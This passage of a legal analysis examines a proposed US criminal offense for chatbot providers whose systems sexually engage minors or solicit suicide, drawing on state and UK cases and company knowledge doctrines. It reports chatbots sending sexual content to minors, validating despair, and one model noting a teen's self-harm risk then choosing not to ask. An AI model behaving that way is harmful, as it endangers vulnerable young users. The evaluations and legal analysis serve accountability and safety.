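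The case went back to the trial judge, who convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's. The Minnesota Court of Appeals' *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2015) upheld only the first conviction, although he argued that he had not caused Drybrough's death because Drybrough had already made up his mind, had received similar information from someone else and died four days after his last contact with Melchert-Dinkel. To prove intent, the state had to show that Melchert-Dinkel acted to bring about the suicide or believed that his help, if successful, would do so. The court found too little evidence even of an attempt to assist Kajouji, who had made her own plan and kept to it despite his suggestions. Melchert-Dinkel served almost six months in jail, according to KROC News' *State Appeals Court To Reconsider Assisted Suicide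 Case*.

The surviving Minnesota crime can apply to organizations. In *State v. Final Exit*, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the conviction of a nonprofit that advocates for a right to die. But a chatbot company would be guilty only if someone there intended to help a user commit suicide. Section 91(c) requires no such intent, but its verbs, which include "solicit" and "induce," cover different speech. A chatbot that gives instructions without urging their use assists in Minnesota's sense but might not solicit or induce suicide. Urging suicide without giving any practical help might violate section 91(c), but it isn't assistance under Minnesota law.

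### Manslaughter by words in Massachusetts

Massachusetts had no statute against encouraging or assisting suicide when 18-year-old Conrad Roy killed himself in 2014. Prosecutors instead charged his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, with involuntary manslaughter. She was 17, and their relationship was mostly by text message and phone.

The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts described the facts in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), which upheld Carter's conviction. Carter at first urged Roy to get treatment, but later she helped him plan his suicide and criticized him for delaying. During the attempt he became frightened and stopped, and she told him over the phone to resume. She stayed on the line but did not call his family or emergency services.

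The charge against Carter required "wanton or reckless" conduct, meaning intentional conduct that is highly likely to cause substantial harm to someone else. Massachusetts courts can judge this by what the defendant knew or by what an ordinary person would have realized. The second test is easier to meet than recklessness under section 91(c), which requires the provider to consciously disregard the risk. The court found that Carter met both tests and said the difficult question was whether she had caused the death.

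The trial judge found that Carter's conduct over almost two weeks had been reckless but had not caused Roy's death, because he was still carrying out his own plan. In the judge's view, Roy broke that chain of "self-causation" when he stopped carrying out the plan, but Carter's instruction then overpowered his will, and she did nothing to save him. On appeal, Carter said she had only encouraged Roy, but the court held that she had coerced him.

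The court also relied on an 1816 case about a prisoner who repeatedly urged the man in the next cell to kill himself. The jury acquitted the prisoner, but the judge had instructed jurors that procuring a suicide by advice could be homicide.

Carter's free-speech defense failed because manslaughter is the crime of causing a death, whether by words or by other means, so the court could treat her words as part of a crime even though suicide itself was legal. That reasoning was not available in Minnesota, where the statute named the forbidden speech, because calling that speech part of a crime would have been circular. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Carter's appeal in January 2020. She left jail that month after serving most of a 15-month term.

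*Carter* would be hard to use as precedent against a chatbot provider. Prosecutors would have to trace a death to the provider's conduct and show that the chatbot had overcome the user's will. The trial judge in *Carter* did not find that the texts Carter sent before the final attempt had overcome the victim's will. Section 91(c) avoids that problem when a chatbot solicits suicide, because it requires neither a death nor an injury.

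### The British offense and chatbots without intent

In the United Kingdom, section 184 of the Online Safety Act 2023, in force since January 2024, makes it a crime to do something capable of encouraging or assisting another person's serious self-harm, with intent to encourage or assist it. The maximum sentence is five years. The Suicide Act 1961 deals with encouraging or assisting suicide in similar terms and allows up to 14 years.

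"Serious" self-harm means grievous bodily harm in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and severe injury in Scotland. Several smaller injuries can add up to that level. Threats and other pressure count as encouragement. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant had a particular person in mind or that anyone was hurt, so they avoid the causation question that was difficult in *Carter*.

Olliers Solicitors' *A Legal First Under the Online Safety Act* identifies Tyler Webb as the first person charged under section 184. He used the messaging app Telegram to encourage a vulnerable woman to harm herself and attempt suicide. He pleaded guilty to one count of encouraging suicide and one of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, and a court in Leicester sentenced him in July 2025.

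Section 184 uses a broader verb than those in section 91(c) but requires intent, whereas section 91(c) allows conviction for recklessness. The difference matters for chatbots because a company can release a dangerous product without anyone there intending a user to get hurt. Section 184 also provides that an internet service is not the sender of messages that pass through it. A chatbot company might not qualify for that exemption, since its own software composes the messages, but prosecutors would still need to prove intent. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* describes the result as a gap in which chatbots can produce dangerous material encouraging self-harm that is not illegal under current online safety rules.

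Parliament has since passed a replacement for section 184. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, extends the offense to encouragement and assistance by any means. It keeps a version of the exemption for internet services. The new offense was not yet in force in August 2026.

In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government opposed this when the bill returned to the House of Commons. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records the Home Office minister Sarah Jones calling regulation "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law" for chatbot risks. She preferred a power to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content.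 Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative member, objected that this approach would deal with harm only after it had happened, and compared it to leaving an aircraft's safety features until after a crash. In June, after the bill had passed, RPC still described the criminal offense as a proposal.

### The gap in federal law

No general federal law makes it a crime to encourage or assist suicide. The federal solicitation statute, section 373 of title 18, applies only to urging someone to commit a federal felony that involves force against another person or their property. Aiding and abetting also requires an underlying federal crime, and suicide is not one.

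Prosecutors have partial substitutes. On military bases and other federal land, they can often apply the criminal law of the surrounding state, including any ban on assisting suicide. Elsewhere, the federal stalking statute covers a course of online conduct that causes substantial emotional distress, with a maximum sentence of life if the victim dies. But the stalker must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to place them under surveillance for one of those purposes. A provider that merely tolerated a dangerous chatbot would lack that intent.

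The prosecution of Lori Drew shows how hard it can be to convict someone when no statute fits. Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, killed herself in 2006 after receiving cruel messages from a fake MySpace account that Drew, a neighbor, helped run. Federal prosecutors charged Drew under a computer-hacking law, on the theory that she had broken MySpace's terms of service. A jury convicted her of three misdemeanors, but the judge threw out the verdict in 2009. Section 91(c) would not have covered the case either, because a person rather than a chatbot wrote the messages.

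### *Hansen* and a speaker with no purpose

The Supreme Court considered the verbs "encourages" and "induces" in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had persuaded more than 450 noncitizens to pay him by falsely promising that they could become citizens through adult adoption. A jury convicted him under a statute that punishes anyone who "encourages or induces" a noncitizen to enter or live in the United States unlawfully. An appeals court struck the statute down because, in ordinary English, its words could criminalize simply advising an undocumented relative to stay.

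The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the two verbs had a specialized meaning in criminal law and covered only solicitation, which is intentionally encouraging an unlawful act, and facilitation, which is helping a wrongdoer with the intention of furthering the offense. The statute did not expressly require intent to bring about the unlawful act, but Barrett found that requirement in the verbs' traditional meaning. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that the majority had rewritten the statute to save it.

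*Hansen* makes the manager's amendment look more cautious than radical, because a court applying the decision might have narrowed "encourages" in the introduced text to something close to solicitation anyway. The committee's choice of "solicits" and "induces" made that narrowing less necessary. *Hansen* might also help prosecutors whose evidence shows a chatbot giving instructions, because facilitation includes providing help. But section 91(c) places "induces" between "solicits" and "coerces", which both describe pressure on someone's decision, so a court might well limit "induces" to persuasion.

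*Hansen* is awkward to apply to a chatbot because its definition of solicitation depends on the speaker's purpose. Hansen wanted his customers to stay in the country so that he could keep taking their money. The verbs in section 91(c) describe what software does, and software has no purposes in law. If a court required the chatbot itself to have an intention, no provider could be guilty of offering one that "solicits".

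A court could instead require the provider to have the intention. But the bill specifies the provider's mental state as knowledge or reckless disregard, and requiring a purpose to cause suicide would make that choice pointless. A defense lawyer could point out that the statute in *Hansen* also mentioned reckless disregard, and the Court still required intent. However, the recklessness in that statute concerned whether the noncitizen's presence was illegal, while in section 91(c) it concerns whether the chatbot solicits, induces or coerces, which is the element to which a court would be adding intent.

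The most workable approach would be to judge the words by their apparent meaning. A jury would ask whether a reasonable person in the minor's position would take the chatbot's words as asking or urging them to do the act. This would distinguish a request from a sympathetic remark without attributing a mind to the software. It would also depart from *Hansen*, where the speaker's intention helped to keep the law from covering protected speech, and would leave open whether section 91(c) could survive a First Amendment challenge without that limit.

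### Three responses to a suicidal teenager

The table compares three hypothetical chatbots, each used by a 15-year-old who has given their age and written that they want to die. The first responds kindly but never suggests talking to a parent, a doctor or a crisis line. The second agrees that the teenager's situation is hopeless and that wanting to die makes sense. The third tells the teenager to end their life. The table assumes that each provider knows how its chatbot responds. The last three columns assume that a person wrote the same words, intending to cause a suicide.

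| Response | Introduced text | Reported text | Minnesota | Massachusetts | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not direct the minor to help | No offense | No offense | No offense | Unlikely to be an offense by itself | Unlikely to be an offense |
| Validates despair | Arguably an offense | Probably no offense | No offense | Offense only if it overpowers the minor's will and causes death | Possible offense |
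| Urges suicide | Offense | Offense | No offense unless it also assists | Offense only if it overpowers the minor's will and causes death | Offense |

The first chatbot failed to mention a crisis line, which might have saved a life, but it has not solicited, induced or coerced anyone, and section 91(c) contains no duty to mention one. Carter's failure to call for help counted against her in Massachusetts, but she had just told Roy to resume the attempt. Some state chatbot laws require providers to respond to suicidal users, so the first chatbot's provider could still face a civil case.

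The second chatbot is the hardest to classify. Under the introduced text, a prosecutor could have argued that it encouraged suicide by making the teenager more confident in the decision. The reported text requires more than agreement with a feeling. The case would be stronger if the chatbot also supported the act, for example by praising a plan or dismissing the teenager's reasons for waiting. Repetition might also matter, since one bleak reply is unlikely to induce anything, but months of similar replies could persuade a teenager who had no other confidant. To rely on "induces" in its ordinary sense, prosecutors would need evidence that the replies influenced what the teenager did, and a defense lawyer would point to other possible causes, such as depression or family trouble.

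The third chatbot plainly solicits suicide, and the offense does not depend on whether the teenager obeys. The same words from a stranger might be legal in Minnesota if they included no practical help. In Massachusetts, they would be manslaughter only if they overcame the teenager's will and caused a death. A British court could convict the stranger even if the teenager ignored the message, but it could not convict a chatbot company on the same basis unless someone there had intended a suicide. Under section 91(c), managers who had read reports of such replies and left the chatbot online would have committed the crime even if they did not want anyone to die.

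## Who could be charged and what they must have known

Courts convicted Michelle Carter and William Melchert-Dinkel for words they had chosen themselves, and judges examined what each had intended or realized. A chatbot's words have no human speaker whose mind a court could examine in the same way. Section 91 instead requires prosecutors to prove that the person who made the chatbot publicly available did so "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" it behaves in one of the forbidden ways.

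Under Section 91, a provider could be guilty of a crime if it knew or suspected that its chatbot tended to expose minors to sexual content or self-harm. The common law has long applied a similar rule to dog owners, who are liable for a bite if they knew that the dog tended to bite. Section 91 sets a lower bar because suspicion can be enough.

### Who makes a chatbot available

The U.S. Senate bill allows a court to fine "any person" who commits either offense, and in federal statutes that phrase normally covers individuals as well as companies. The easiest defendant to identify is a company that runs a chatbot under its own name. In the press release from Senator Hawley's office, a sponsor promised to hold "companies criminally accountable" when their products push minors to self-harm. Neither offense requires a minimum number of users or amount of revenue, so a student who puts a homemade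 chatbot on a free website could commit the same crime as a company with hundreds of millions of users.

It is less certain whether executives could be charged. An executive who personally decides to launch a chatbot or keep it online arguably makes it available. Federal law also punishes anyone who deliberately helps or causes another person to commit a federal crime. In either case, prosecutors would have to prove what the executive personally knew or suspected, because the law attributes employees' knowledge to the company, not to their boss. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. That decision is unlikely to apply to section 91 because it involved a food and drug crime that required no guilty mind.

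Many chatbots come from businesses that build on another firm's model. If a game studio licenses a model and uses it to offer the public a talking wizard character, the studio has made a chatbot publicly available, even though it didn't train the model. It is unclear whether the model's supplier has done so too. The supplier might argue that it sold a component to a business. A prosecutor might answer that anyone with a credit card can sign up for the supplier's service and talk to the model directly.

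When two firms split the work, each may also know only part of the relevant facts. The supplier may have test results showing that the model produces erotic text, while the studio knows that most of its players are 13. Courts sometimes combine what one company's employees know, but that doctrine does not extend to separate companies. The studio could be reckless if the supplier had passed on the test results, or if players' parents had complained.

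The hardest question is whether publishers of open weights could be charged. Weights are the numbers that encode a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer. The bill defines a chatbot as a "service or software application" that accepts input and generates responses. A file of weights does neither until someone loads it into other software, so a publisher could argue that it has released only a component of a chatbot. If the publisher also hosts a public demonstration or bundles the weights with a chat program, it has probably made a chatbot available.

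Even if courts treated the weights as a chatbot, they would have to decide when the publisher stopped making it available. A company that learns of a problem can take down its download page but cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded. Users may also have retrained those copies to remove safeguards, and a publisher could reasonably argue that the altered model is someone else's chatbot.

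App stores could also be charged, because the words "make publicly available" are broad enough to cover offering other companies' chatbots. A prosecutor would still need evidence that someone at the store knew or suspected what a particular chatbot did, such as proof that an employee read parents' complaints and left the app available.

### Reckless disregard in trafficking and immigration cases

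The bill does not define "reckless disregard", so courts would probably look to other federal crimes that use the phrase. One is harboring a noncitizen who is in the United States unlawfully, under section 1324 of title 8. A leading decision on the mental state this crime requires is *United States v. Tydingco* (2018), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where many of the largest chatbot companies are based.

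Lili Tydingco took in a child, X.N., in the Northern Mariana Islands, a U.S. territory where Tydingco lived, and enrolled her in a public school. Tydingco told an agent that she had the child's passport and had seen an immigration form allowing a stay until November 2013. X.N. remained until February 2015, and a jury convicted Tydingco of harboring. According to the legal blog Devin's Digest (2018), the trial judge had told jurors that reckless disregard meant being aware of facts that, reasonably considered, indicated "a substantial and unjustifiable risk".

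The appeals court reversed the conviction, partly because that definition was incomplete. The jury had to find that Tydingco was aware of facts suggesting a risk and that she actually inferred the risk from them. A person can see a date on a form without thinking about what it means. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2018), the Ninth Circuit had already overturned a conviction for transporting a noncitizen because of the same mistake. The court's model jury instruction on that crime, *7.2 Alien—Illegal Transportation or Attempted Transportation*, notes that reckless disregard has both an objective and a subjective part.

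Authorities differ on what the defendant must have inferred. *Tydingco* refers to an inference "of risk", while the Ninth Circuit's model instruction for harboring, *7.3 Alien—Harboring or Attempted Harboring*, refers to an inference that the person "was in fact" in the country unlawfully. If a court applied the instruction's wording to section 91, someone at the provider would have to have concluded that the chatbot engages in the prohibited conduct. Under *Tydingco*'s wording, it would be enough that someone had concluded it might. Courts are more likely to follow *Tydingco*, because the instruction's wording would make recklessness almost the same as knowledge.

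Section 1591 of title 18, on sex trafficking, uses similar words about a victim's age. Under the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *20.25 Sex Trafficking of Children*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant either knew the victim was under 18 or showed reckless disregard of the victim's age. According to the legal research site Midpage's summary of *United States v. Terrell Banker*, the federal appeals court in Richmond rejected Banker's argument that the statute required actual knowledge of age.

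Prosecutors in trafficking cases often don't need to prove even recklessness about the victim's age, because section 1591(c) removes that requirement if the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to observe the victim. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held in *United States v. Robinson* that this clause imposes strict liability as to age. Section 91 has no equivalent, and the reasoning behind the clause would not fit most providers because they never see their users.

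Two other features of section 1591 are relevant to businesses. The Ninth Circuit's *20.26 Sex Trafficking of Children or by Force, Fraud, or Coercion* explains that a person can be guilty of benefiting from a trafficking venture if they know or recklessly disregard what it does. But a charge of advertising a victim requires knowledge, so Congress set the higher standard for the listed act that most resembles publishing. The GUARD Act accepts recklessness throughout, although the product it regulates consists almost entirely of speech.

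All these cases concern a true-or-false fact about one person, such as a passenger's immigration status or a girl's age, while Section 91 concerns how software behaves across perhaps millions of conversations. A provider may know for certain what happened in one conversation but have little idea how often the same thing happens in others.

### Adding up what a company knows

In *United States v. Bank of New England*, the 1987 case that allowed a jury to combine employees' knowledge, a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing the teller several checks at once, each for less than that amount. Federal law required the bank to report such withdrawals, and it failed to do so 31 times. Some employees knew about the withdrawals and others understood the reporting rule. The judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew within the scope of their jobs.

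The appeals court in Boston approved that instruction because large companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not escape liability by doing so. It also pointed to evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. Later courts have been more cautious. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government prove a guilty mind by combining innocent knowledge from different employees.

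Suppose a chatbot company's test team knows that the model sometimes writes erotic scenes, its marketing team knows that a fifth of its users are in high school, and the two teams never talk to each other. Under *Bank of New England*, a jury might find that the company knew both facts. But recklessness in the Ninth Circuit requires someone to infer the risk, and neither team has the information to do that. The teams' combined knowledge can show what the company could have concluded, but it is weaker proof that anyone did conclude it. Prosecutors would therefore look for a meeting, message or approval in which someone considered both facts.

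### Meta's chatbot standards

An internal Meta document shows what such evidence might look like. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules for the company's assistant and its chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Global News carried the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In the document's examples, a chatbot could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that he or she was "a masterpiece", but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

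According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. If the relevant departments had all approved the same document, a prosecutor would not need to combine what different employees knew to show what the company knew. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic but said that the examples were erroneous and that it had removed them.

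The standards would still be incomplete evidence for a charge under section 91(b), which does not cover flirting. Meta's response might help prosecutors more, because its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company's policies prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. A company that knows such a ban sometimes fails has reason to suspect that some minors are getting explicit replies.

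Documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general describe conduct closer to the offense. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the internal documents indicate that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. If a future chief executive approved access after such a warning, prosecutors would have one person who knew of the risk, knew that minors would use the product and decided to go ahead.

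The details are more ambiguous. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* describes messages indicating that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. A defense lawyer would cite his opposition to argue that he believed explicit conversations would not happen. Some of the warnings also concerned romantic personas of minors, created for adults. Meta's head of child safety policy called these "not advisable or defensible" in a January 2024 message quoted in Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*. Section 91(b) covers them only if a minor is using the chatbot. Stone said that the state's account was inaccurate and relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots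 Online*.

Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported in February on Meta's own tests of an unreleased product. Testing a product before release is not an offense under section 91. That spring, a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a civil trial about its protection of children online, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026).

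The Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors could not charge Meta for anything it did before section 91 took effect. They could still use older documents to show what a company knew if the same problem continued afterward. Outside warnings would also count as evidence of knowledge if someone at the company read them. The Office of Senator Edward Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* cites a letter about chatbots that Markey sent to Zuckerberg in September 2023, almost two years before the Reuters report.

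### Tests with simulated teenagers

A provider can also learn about its chatbot from researchers who test it. The largest recent study, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was published in November and ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios involving teenagers aged 13 to 17, and the researchers expanded them into 983 versions in which the teenager confided less, refused help or kept pressing after the chatbot set a limit. One language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another graded the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria.

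The researchers ran the scenarios with and without an instruction that told the chatbot the user was a teenager and set out safety rules. The overall failure rate was 43.3 percent without the instruction and 24.9 percent with it. Failures on the criterion about romantic or sexual relationships fell from 26 percent to 5 percent. That result could matter in a prosecution, because a defendant would find it hard to justify leaving a known risk in place when a paragraph of instructions would remove most of it.

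These percentages include failures that would not be crimes. In one example, a 14-year-old pressed a chatbot to say "I love you", and it eventually did. The researchers counted that as a failure, but it would be legal under section 91(b). More than half of responses failed on indirect signs of suicide risk even with the instruction, but missing a warning sign is not soliciting suicide. The scoring also raises the rates, because a chatbot that failed a criterion in any version of a scenario was counted as failing it for the whole scenario. The researchers tested the models through their developer interfaces, so an app with extra filters might do better.

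Some of the chatbots recorded their reasoning before they replied. One wrote in its reasoning that a teenager was still thinking about self-harm, then decided not to ask about it. That text would not count as the provider's knowledge until an employee read it.

KORA, a child-safety testing project, examined finished apps in *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*. It had software pose as children aged 10 to 17 on 11 popular apps with default settings. The software held four conversations with each app on each of 26 risks, 1,144 in all, and KORA graded 47 percent as failing. The apps handled explicit dangers such as sexual abuse better than subtle ones such as emotional attachment. The failures included helping a student cheat in an exam, so the 47 percent is also weak evidence of crime. KORA acknowledges that software may not write as real children do and that short conversations miss what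 develops over weeks.

Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, a smaller investigation of xAI's chatbot, provides the most direct evidence on sexual content. It found that in long conversations, a red panda character offered to teenage users began to answer in the voices of adult companions and gave access to erotic role-play. If someone at the provider read that finding and left the feature unchanged, prosecutors would have strong evidence of recklessness, but they would still need proof that the same thing happened to an actual minor.

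Tests of how chatbots respond to violence often measure behavior that section 91(c) does not prohibit. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* (2026) describes an investigation in which researchers posed as distressed teenagers planning school shootings and bombings. A chatbot that helps with a teenager's existing plan has behaved dangerously, but it has not necessarily solicited or induced the violence.

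### Two conversations in a thousand

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose chatbot. It tests the chatbot in 1,000 conversations with simulated 15-year-old users, and in two of them the chatbot erotically describes a sexual act listed in the bill. The company expects minors to have a million conversations with it each month. At the same rate, about 2,000 of those would contain forbidden material.

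That estimate is rough, because two results in 1,000 are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 0.02 to 0.7 percent, or 240 to 7,200 conversations a month. The tests may also have been harder than ordinary use. Still, anyone who understood the figures would expect the product to do this to real minors soon after release.

We assume that it does. Nobody at the company wanted the result, so there is no intent. The table compares the other mental states for four courses of action. Only knowledge or recklessness can lead to a conviction under section 91.

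| What the company does | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the chatbot unchanged | Arguable at first; clear once complaints or logs confirm it | Likely | Yes | Yes |
| Fixes the problem, tests again and releases | No, unless it learns that the problem continues | Unlikely | Probably not | Yes |
| Stops testing after the two results and releases | Arguable, as with an unchanged release | Likely | Yes | Yes |
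| Never tests at all | No, unless it learns another way | Only if someone suspected the problem | Probably | Yes |

If the company releases the chatbot unchanged, its best defense is that 0.2 percent is not a substantial risk, though the number of users weakens that argument. A prosecutor might even prove knowledge, because the Model Penal Code treats people as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not.

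The company that fixes the chatbot has good evidence that it did not disregard the risk. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a civil case about prison violence, the Supreme Court applied the criminal law's standard of recklessness and held that officials who respond reasonably to a known risk are not liable even if the harm occurs. But another 1,000 test conversations without a failure would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because the company would have about a 14 percent chance of that result even if the true failure rate were still 0.2 percent. To be reasonably confident that it had cut the rate by 90 percent, it would need about 15,000 conversations without a failure.

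Under the bill's wording, even this careful company could still be charged. Suppose the fix works well, but its managers later find in the logs 20 forbidden conversations a month out of a million. The company's reasonable response is a defense to a charge of recklessness, because it shows that the company did not disregard the risk, but it is not clearly a defense to a charge of acting knowingly. The managers know that the chatbot still has these conversations, and section 91 has no exception for providers that have done their best.

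Stopping the tests does not help either, because employees still know what the earlier tests showed. An email saying "let's not find out how bad this is" would help prosecutors argue that the company deliberately avoided the truth, which courts can treat as knowledge.

### When a rare output becomes a fact

The offense requires the "fact" that the chatbot engages minors in the forbidden conduct, but the bill sets no minimum number of incidents. In ordinary English, the present tense often describes a habit, so people would not say that a man smokes because he tried one cigarette at 16. But they would say that a car stalls if it does so once in every 500 starts, because drivers expect it never to stall. A jury could reasonably apply the same thinking to a chatbot that rarely engages minors in the forbidden conduct, because people expect it never to do so.

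The plural "minors" is unlikely to settle the question. Under federal law, plural words in statutes generally include the singular, and paragraph (B) of the sexual-content offense refers to "a minor." Providers would argue that courts should resolve the doubt in the defendant's favor.

If one incident were enough, nearly every large provider might be at risk of prosecution. The Reason Foundation objected to the introduced text because developers cannot fully predict what their systems will produce, which remains true under the reported text. A chatbot that had one forbidden conversation per million could still have several a month if enough minors used it. Many jurors would probably call this a malfunction, especially if the provider fixed each problem it found. Two incidents in 1,000 conversations, left uncorrected, would look much more like something the chatbot does.

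A percentage alone is therefore not a sensible test. At a rate of 0.2 percent, a small app with 500 conversations a month would produce about one forbidden conversation, while the company in the example would produce 2,000. A court would probably consider how often the problem recurred and how long the provider left it unfixed after learning of it.

### Whether companies would stop testing

The bill as introduced gave companies a reason to avoid testing their chatbots, and the version reported by committee does not entirely remove it. A company that ran 1,000 test conversations would have created a record that prosecutors could use. If it had never tested and nobody there suspected the problem, it would probably escape conviction.

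This incentive is probably weak for large companies. Researchers, journalists and parents already test their products, and an email with the results can put a company on notice. Testing in 2025 was often simple. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate used 20 prepared prompts for each of three invented 13-year-olds. The 2026 studies show that outsiders can now run thousands of conversations that adapt to the chatbot's replies. A large provider that stopped testing would lose the chance to find and fix problems before others reported them.

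Small developers have more to gain from ignorance, because outside researchers rarely test obscure apps. These developers may also lack the money to fix problems they find. Congress could weaken the incentive to avoid testing by protecting providers that test in good faith and act promptly on the results. Section 223(d), on obscene communications to minors, already has a similar defense.

### Knowing which users are minors

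The bill requires age checks only for AI companions, but both crimes apply to all chatbots. A provider of a general-purpose assistant could therefore face a charge over conversations with minors even though it had no duty to check their ages.

The provider must have known or suspected that minors were involved, but it would not have to know a particular user's age, because the mental state requirement concerns what the chatbot does with minors in general. That knowledge or suspicion will rarely be difficult to prove against the provider of a popular assistant. According to Pew Research figures cited in Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, 54 percent of American teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork.

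A provider whose terms bar minors could still be reckless if its employees knew that many teenagers ignored the rule. Anthropic had such a rule, barring users under 18, when Common Sense Media tested its chatbot, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*. A provider that asks users for their age could also be reckless if its employees knew that many teenagers lied.

The provider most at risk of being charged may be one that deliberately offers erotic chat to adults. It already knows that its chatbot produces erotic descriptions, so the only remaining question is whether it knew or suspected that minors were receiving them. This would give it a strong reason to check users' ages, even though the bill does not require this for a general-purpose assistant that is not a companion.

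In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) proposes a less intrusive way to identify some minors. Parents could set a "child flag" on a device, which would pass it to apps and websites without sending an identity document. Under section 91, a provider that received the flag and kept sending erotic text could hardly deny knowing that the user was a child. A missing flag would be weaker evidence of the user's age, since many parents would never set one.

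If a provider learns its users' ages, prosecutors can more easily prove what it knew, but the provider can also give its chatbot the kind of instructions that reduced failures in the tests by Mock and colleagues. A provider that avoids learning users' ages gives up that protection, and it may still be reckless if it suspects that many users are children.

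## The $250,000 fine and the separate civil penalties

The bill's two $250,000 figures are easy to confuse. The criminal fine applies "per offense" under section 91, and the civil penalty applies "for each violation" of the bill's other rules. In the U.S. Senate bill, civil penalties apply only to violations of sections 5 and 6 and of regulations made under them. Neither version of the bill imposes a civil penalty when a chatbot solicits minors sexually or promotes suicide, but the law firm Baker Botts, summarizing the introduced text, wrote that companies could face "a fine and civil penalty" of up to $100,000 per offense for this conduct.

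The same product could lead to both a civil penalty and a criminal fine. If a provider skipped the age checks on its companion app and the app then generated an erotic story for a 14-year-old, the provider might face a civil suit over the checks and a prosecution over the story.

### The duties behind the civil penalty

Section 5 covers accounts, age checks and disclosures. A companion's provider would have to check each user's age once and then again "periodically", at intervals the bill does not specify. It could hire an outside firm to do the checks but would remain liable, and the firm could not have close ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

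The provider and the firm could collect only the data they need, would have to encrypt it in transit, and could not keep it longer than necessary. Neither could share it with "any other entity". Read literally, this rule would stop a provider from forwarding a user's passport photo to the firm it hired. The firm would have to collect the photo itself and tell the provider only whether the user is an adult.

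A public chatbot would have to show the notices, and it could not claim to be human when a user asks or present itself as a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer.

Section 6 bans companions for minors once the age check "determines that an individual is a minor". A provider therefore probably does not violate it if a reasonable check mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult. The ban has no exception for parental consent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation gives the example of a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. The parent could open the account as a verified adult, but the bill is unclear on whether the child could then use it.

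Sections 5 and 6 do not mention a mental state. If a software update accidentally removed the opening notice, the provider could apparently owe a penalty even if nobody there knew of the fault or had reason to suspect it.

### Who can enforce which part

| | Crimes in section 91 | Duties in sections 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Attorney General | Prosecution, with a fine of up to $250,000 per offense | Civil suit for an injunction, penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, restitution and other relief |
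| State attorneys general | No role | Civil suit for an injunction only |
| Families | No right to sue; a judge may order restitution after a conviction | No right to sue; the Attorney General may seek restitution |

Published accounts of the bill most often get the states' role wrong. Only the federal government can prosecute or collect penalties under the bill. Nhando (2026), in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, writes that the bill limits enforcement "exclusively to state attorneys general". EFF wrongly includes the states when it describes fines of up to $250,000 "enforced by both federal and state officials". Duball correctly reports that both levels of government can enforce the civil duties, but does not mention that states cannot seek the penalties or that the bill creates crimes.

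A court can still fine a provider that disobeys an injunction obtained by a state. States can sue in federal or state court, but only over violations of sections 5 and 6. The introduced text allowed them to sue over any violation "of this Act", and a state might have argued that this included the crimes, but the manager's amendment ruled that out. States could still enforce their own chatbot laws if those are at least as protective as the GUARD Act, and some of those laws provide for damages.

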